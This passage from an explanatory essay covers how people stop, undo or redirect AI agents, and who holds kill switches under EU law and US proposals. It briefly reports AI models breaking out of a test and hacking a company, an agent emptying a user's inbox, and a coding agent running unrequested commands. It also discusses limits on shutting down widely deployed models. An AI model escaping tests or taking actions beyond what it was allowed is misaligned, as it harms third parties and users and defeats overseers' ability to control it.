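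In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design for faster databases, other people can use the results of a job before it finishes, so undoing the job has to account for their work. The same problem arises with agents. Microsoft warns that restoring the original data can overwrite changes others have made since. Suppose the trip agent blocks out Tuesday in a shared calendar, and a colleague moves a review to Wednesday to fit around it. Restoring the calendar to its state before the run would also erase the colleague's change, whereas a compensating action would remove only the agent's entry.

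Microsoft's example is also a trip, in which a customer has booked three flights but the chosen hotel can't provide a room. Offering a different hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and Microsoft says the customer should make that decision.

A traveller might press Stop after an agent has booked a flight that would cost $120 to cancel. Cancelling it would be a new action, taken after the traveller has told the agent to do nothing more, and they might prefer to pay the airline $50 to move the flight to Thursday. A Stop button should therefore leave the flight booked and offer cancellation as a separate choice. It could reasonably release an unpaid hold on a room without asking.

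Compensation can also fail, for example because the airline's website is down. Microsoft recommends recording the process's progress so that it can resume from the step that failed, and making each step idempotent so that repeating it does no harm. If compensation keeps failing, the system should alert a person and explain why. Pan wants the screen that showed "stopped" to show these results too, including any reversal that the software has stopped retrying and left to a person.

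Who or what chooses the compensating action also matters. *SagaLLM* (2025) adapts sagas to AI agents by saving each action's inputs and outputs and tracking which actions depend on which. If a hotel booking depends on a flight, the system can then reverse both. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating action and fill in its details, and that the model may get these wrong.

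Pan would instead have the developer of each tool declare in advance whether its actions are reversible, and treat them as irreversible if the developer isn't sure. That seems safer after a stop, since the traveller may have pressed the button because the model was making mistakes.

### The limits of undo

Compensating actions have effects of their own. As Pan points out, cancelling a meeting sends a notice to everyone invited. The flight refund leaves the traveller $120 short and may take days to arrive.

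Some actions cannot be reversed. Pan lists an email that someone has read and a bank transfer past the time limit for reversing it. The traveller can send the client a correction, but by then the client may have cancelled something else to keep Tuesday free.

Little research on agents deals with undoing their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep memories and carry on between sessions, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. This figure doesn't show how many commercial products have rollback, and some of the 435 works may have studied agents that did nothing worth reversing.

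### Redirecting instead of stopping

The traveller may want to redirect the agent rather than stop it, for example by saying "Make it Thursday instead." A redirection changes the instructions and lets the run continue. This keeps useful work, such as a list of hotels near the client's office, but the model has to identify which earlier results are now wrong.

People often stop an agent and then send it another message. In one session that Baumann and colleagues collected, a user asked a coding agent to update a project's README file, which introduces the project to readers. The agent started running installation commands, so the user interrupted it and resent the request word for word. Some toolkits support this directly. In AgentScope, an interrupted agent keeps a consistent record of the conversation and can continue as soon as the user sends a new message.

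*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle new instructions partway through a job. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a map, an online shop and a discussion forum. A simulated user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or drops a condition. The message normally arrives once the agent has taken 60 percent as many actions as it took in an uninterrupted run.

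In one task, the agent compares the walking and driving times to a university. After it has started, the user adds that the journey begins at Randyland. An agent that handles this well changes the starting point on the map, recalculates both routes and reports the new difference. In the failed run that Zou and colleagues describe, the old starting point stayed in the form, so the agent gave the times for the wrong journey. The trip agent could fail in the same way if it agreed to Thursday but then booked a hotel for Tuesday night.

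When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 50 percent of the tasks within 10 further actions and 55 percent within 30. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, reached about 23 percent. All six made most of their progress in the first 10 actions, so a user who redirects an agent and sees no sign of the change after 10 actions should probably stop it.

Opus was clearly using the new information, because it met the final requirements in only 13 percent of the tasks when it never got the message. It is harder to say how much the interruption itself hurt, because Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted runs with runs that never got the message, not with runs that had the full instructions from the start. Some of the interrupted runs may have failed because the tasks were difficult.

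In another test, the user sent up to three messages, each with information the agent needed. Opus's success rate rose from 21 percent after one message to 42 percent after three, presumably because it knew more about the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse after the third message than after the second, which Zou and colleagues take as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones. The drop was one task out of 165, so it is weak evidence of interference.

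InterruptBench tests how agents handle changed instructions, so an agent could score well on it and still keep running after a user presses Stop. Developers have released stronger models since the paper came out, and current agents probably score higher.

Even with a better model, the traveller would benefit from pausing the agent before redirecting it. The pause stops the agent from booking a hotel for Tuesday while the traveller is still typing, and lets them check the new plan before the agent spends more money.

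### When stopping costs too much

If stopping a run deletes the work so far, people have a reason to delay stopping it. Horvitz's rule for when a program should act also applies to a person deciding whether to press Stop. Stopping is the better choice when the probability that the run is going wrong is greater than *L* / (*H* + *L*), where *H* is the harm a bad run does by continuing and *L* is the value of the work lost by stopping a good run.

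Suppose a bad booking would cost the traveller $140, and losing the agent's research would cost them $60 worth of time. The traveller should stop the agent only if they are more than 30 percent sure that something is wrong. If a checkpoint saves most of the research and cuts the loss to $5, the threshold falls to about 3 percent, so a vague suspicion is enough reason to stop.

People who hesitate to press a Stop button that discards unsaved work may be right to wait, and aren't necessarily falling for the sunk-cost fallacy that Nielsen described. But as unsaved work builds up, a user needs stronger evidence of a problem to justify stopping. The longest runs therefore require the strongest evidence, even though they have had the most time to go wrong.

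Agentic AI Wiki's *Interruption, Steering & Handoff* claims that an interruption that discards ten minutes of progress "trains users never to interrupt". This is plausible, but it is design advice rather than a finding about users.

User studies offer only indirect evidence on whether accumulated work discourages people from stopping a system. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) found that developers working with a coding agent cut it off early in 39 percent of the responses in which it took more than three actions, compared with 9 percent of shorter ones. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because a longer response gives people more time to interrupt and more to object to, and unwanted code is fairly easy to throw away. Still, one participant complained of having to "force delete things" after the agent took over and made a mess.

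The comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing work from people's other reasons for stopping or carrying on. An experiment could do so by giving everyone the same run that is going badly and timing how long they take to press a Stop button, which would keep the work for half of them and delete it for the other half. The first group would need to know that their work is safe, because a checkpoint won't make people stop sooner if they don't know about it. The button or the text beside it should therefore make clear what the user will keep.

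## Who is able to switch the system off

A Stop button that preserves the clerk's work is useful only if the clerk is allowed to press it. If the clerk's employer rents the invoice agent from the company that makes it, four parties could have a way to switch the agent off.

| Holder | What they can halt | What they may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| The user (the clerk) | This run | Harm to people outside the office |
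| The organisation deploying the agent (the employer) | Every run in the company | A few wrong invoices among thousands |
| The maker | The agent for all its customers | What any one customer wanted |
| The state | Any system whose maker or deployer must obey its orders | Anything short of a public emergency |

The maker will not suspend the agent for thousands of customers just because one clerk has found an old account number, and it should not. A switch held by a maker or a government can therefore protect the public from a dangerous system and still leave the clerk unable to stop the invoices. The clerk's button, in turn, cannot stop a copy of the same agent that is breaking into another company's servers.

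Even if the maker shuts down the model, the clerk's run may continue, because a script that the agent has already started on the employer's server can keep running.

### When someone else switches it off

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new Anthropic models, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models.

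The government may have had good reason to act, but customers the order did not cover also lost access to the models, because the company could not separate them from those it did cover.

A remote shutdown in the middle of a job can take control away from the user as much as a missing Stop button does. If the trip agent had lost access to its model after buying the flight, the traveller would have had a ticket but no hotel, and no say in when the work stopped. The usability argument against runs that users cannot stop therefore also applies to stops imposed on them.

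Manufacturers can also remotely disable or delete things people have already paid for. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company that sold the books didn't have the rights to them. Amazon refunded the price and apologised, but a student who had been annotating *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for school was left with notes that referred to a missing text.

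A maker can keep its switch and still reduce this harm by warning users before using it. If an emergency leaves no time for a warning, the maker can send the traveller a list of what the agent has booked afterwards.

### WhatsApp and Firefox

Users and makers argue more often about whether a feature can be turned off than about emergencies. In March 2025 Meta began adding its AI assistant to WhatsApp in Europe, where it appeared as a coloured circle on the main screen. Users complained that they couldn't remove it. In April WhatsApp told the BBC that the assistant was "entirely optional", and compared it to other permanent parts of the app, such as channels.

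Both sides had a point, since using the assistant was optional but users couldn't remove it. Deleting the conversation with it left the circle on the screen. A setting called Advanced Chat Privacy, which WhatsApp introduced the same month, prevents people in a chat from using its messages for AI features, but it covers one chat at a time and doesn't remove the assistant from the app. Because WhatsApp offered no general off setting, users had no saved choice that an update could preserve.

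Italy's competition authority opened an investigation in July 2025 into whether Meta had abused its market position by adding the assistant without users asking for it. In November it widened the case to cover new terms that would keep rival chatbots off WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms during the investigation. The European Commission opened its own case about the terms, also in December. Letting rivals in gives people more assistants to choose from but doesn't help those who want none. The original Italian complaint was closer to what users had objected to.

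The WhatsApp assistant is a fairly weak example of lost control, though. It does very little unless someone asks it something, so ignoring it works about as well as switching it off. An off setting matters more for a feature that runs unprompted, like an activity tracker's background step counting.

Mozilla added a switch called "Block AI enhancements" to the desktop version of Firefox 148, released in February 2026. It blocks the browser's generative AI features, including any that Mozilla adds later, and the pop-ups that promote them. Users can also block features individually. At release, these included translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggestions for grouping tabs, link previews and a chatbot in the sidebar. Mozilla said that users' choices would stay in place when the browser updated.

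The switch also covers AI features added to the browser after February, so a user who wants no AI doesn't have to look through the settings after every update. But Mozilla still decides what counts as an AI enhancement, so the user depends on Mozilla to label new features honestly. The switch also doesn't affect AI on websites, such as a summary at the top of a page of search results.

People can replace Firefox with another browser in a few minutes. Leaving WhatsApp is much harder because a person's friends and relatives have to leave too. An off setting therefore matters more to WhatsApp users, and Meta is under less pressure to offer one. This is probably a better argument for regulating such settings than the annoyance of seeing the coloured Meta AI circle.

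### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest in law to a general duty to provide a stop control. Makers of high-risk systems must design each system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure and bring it to a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, but probably not having an agent send invoices.

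The organisation that deploys a high-risk AI system chooses who can stop it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires it to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employee at a benefits office may therefore have a Stop button, while the person applying for benefits has none. Authority is especially important because an overseer who fears a reprimand for halting the queue may not press the button.

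These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a company that doesn't comply. This is closer to a recall of faulty cars than to an emergency stop, because the Commission first has to assess the model and consider what the company offers to do about the problem.

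The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, protects anyone near a machine. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop, on terms much like those in ISO's standard. For self-driving mobile machines, it also provides for a supervisor who can stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe position. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive that already required emergency stops, so those in factories will change little.

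Of these European laws, only the Digital Services Act gives a choice directly to ordinary users. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. The law doesn't give users a way to turn off the feed itself, so a person who chooses that version still gets recommendations, perhaps in order of date.

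People have little control over a feature if it keeps turning back on after they switch it off. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram returned Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling. The court ordered Meta to keep users' choice when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. Meta said it would appeal. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case, since few individual users would go to court over the order of their posts.

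### The American proposals

American politicians spent much of 2026 discussing a "kill switch", an emergency stop for the most powerful AI models. Two bills in Congress and a plan in California differ on who would control it.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23, a week after OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require makers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a maker to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

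A company without a working switch would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order would face up to $20 million a day. Roll Call adds that the federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

One trigger for an order is a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. An agent that works as its developer intended but against its user's wishes would therefore not qualify. No developer intended Summer Yue's agent to empty her inbox, but Homeland Security would be very unlikely to intervene in such a case.

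Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

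Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, describes the bill's failure as the latest of several failures in Congress to advance AI legislation. Senators in both parties had expected it to fail. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the AI bills before the Senate that week, although the heads of several AI companies were already asking for regulation.

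California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18 that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order asked experts to consider a switch, alongside independent audits. The order did not oblige any company to build a switch. It also told officials to check regularly that any such switch works, according to Stan.

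Newsom named four advisers within the week. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) says the ideas they would consider include placing independent inspectors inside AI companies. Their recommendations came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says companies should have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

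Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the state's power is meant as a backup that would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

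| Law or proposal | Who could stop the system | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Staff chosen by the deploying organisation | High-risk AI systems | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | People near the machine | Most machinery | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | The user | Profiling in recommendations on very large platforms | In force |
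| AI Kill Switch Act | The maker, or the state by order | The most powerful models | Introduced in the House in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The maker | Advanced models sold in the US | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| California's recommendations | The maker, or the state if the maker refuses | Large AI systems | Awaiting a bill |

The American proposals would not give the clerk a Stop button. They are about dangers to the public, so it would be unfair to fault them for leaving out office software. Still, a politician's claim that a kill switch keeps humans in control is true of very few people.

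### Would a kill switch work?

Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the House bill a "commonsense safeguard". Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, also supports it. He said no law now guarantees that makers of the most powerful models can shut them down when they malfunction or escape control, and that the bill would fix this.

The proposals combine a duty to build a switch with a power to order its use. The duty is probably more useful. When OpenAI took two and a half hours to end a training run in September, an order from Washington would not have sped it up, because the company was not refusing to stop, but a requirement to test the automatic stop beforehand might have. The power to give orders is meant for cases where a company could stop its model but won't, perhaps because a suspension would drive away customers.

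A company may also find it hard to shut down a widely used model, even if it wants to. Stan, citing a Bloomberg report, explains that large models run in data centres around the world, built so that no single failure can take them offline. If one centre loses power, others take over its work. This helps customers, but a shutdown has to reach every centre, and the company may not control them all.

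Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers from training that make the model work, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that the company can't switch off. Bengio and colleagues describe the spread of released weights as irreversible and say the best of these models are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. An order to the company wouldn't stop the copies, and an American order might not bind the people running them abroad.

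A kill switch is still useful, even though these are reasons not to rely on it alone. Both of OpenAI's incidents began in tests or training that the company ran itself, before the model had spread anywhere. A model is easiest to stop at that stage, and California's recommendations cover training as well as release. For models already on the market, companies that rent out computing power could also hold a switch, since they can cut off a customer whose own software has stopped responding.

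Paul's question about prescriptions raises a different problem, because a shutdown stops everything a general-purpose model does, which may include both checking drug doses and writing advertisements. ISO does not allow a machine's emergency stop to create new hazards. The same principle would require hospitals to have a way of working without the model before anyone switches it off. Lieu and Moran's bill allows an order to slow a model down, which could be enough in some emergencies. Paul was also right that scope matters, but a bill can be limited to the most powerful models, and a badly drawn limit should be redrawn.

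### People who never used the system

When an automated system at a benefits office cuts someone's benefits, the system's user is the office, and the claimant may not know the system exists. The claimant has no say in whether the system starts and can't stop it, even though the cut may leave them unable to pay the rent.

A person affected by an automated decision, such as a benefits claimant, has at most a legal means of halting the system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made by automated means alone. Exceptions include decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and a benefits office may well be acting under such a law. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously harms someone. Both rights can help a claimant get a mistake corrected,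 but neither automatically keeps the payments going in the meantime.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a welfare office must hold a hearing before it cuts off a recipient's payments. In effect, this lets the recipient pause the cut until someone has heard the case. The rule applies however the office reached its decision, and the recipient doesn't have to understand the software. Six years later, the Court declined to extend the rule to disability benefits, partly because it thought those recipients were less likely to be destitute. People who lose their appeal may also have to pay back what they received while waiting.

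An appeal stops only one of a system's decisions, and stopping the whole system can take a long time, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. From 2016 the government used automated calculations to bill people who had received benefits. The calculations spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over every fortnight. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could therefore appear to have been earning while claiming, and be billed for money they did not owe.

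Madeleine Masterton challenged such a debt in court in early 2019. The government dropped the debt, but the scheme kept running. A second challenge, by Deanna Amato, continued even after the government refunded her money. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and later that month it conceded in court that Amato's debt was unlawful. It later promised to refund about A$720 million on 470,000 debts.

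Robodebt did not use artificial intelligence, and its staff could have stopped it at any time, but the people who received the bills could not. Thousands of individual complaints did not stop it, partly because each person saw only their own wrong debt and only the government could see the pattern.

Organisations can sometimes get a system switched off on behalf of people who couldn't do it alone. Civil rights groups and a trade union brought a case against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to pick out people for fraud investigations. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using the system. By then, SyRI had been legal for about five years.

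A faster method would tie the stop to appeals. A benefits office could commit in advance to suspend automated cuts if, say, one in five appealed decisions turned out to be wrong, and to keep paying everyone affected until it had found the cause. The office would need to set the threshold carefully, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Someone outside the office, such as an ombudsman, should probably control the switch, because an office that saves money from the errors has a reason to leave the system on.
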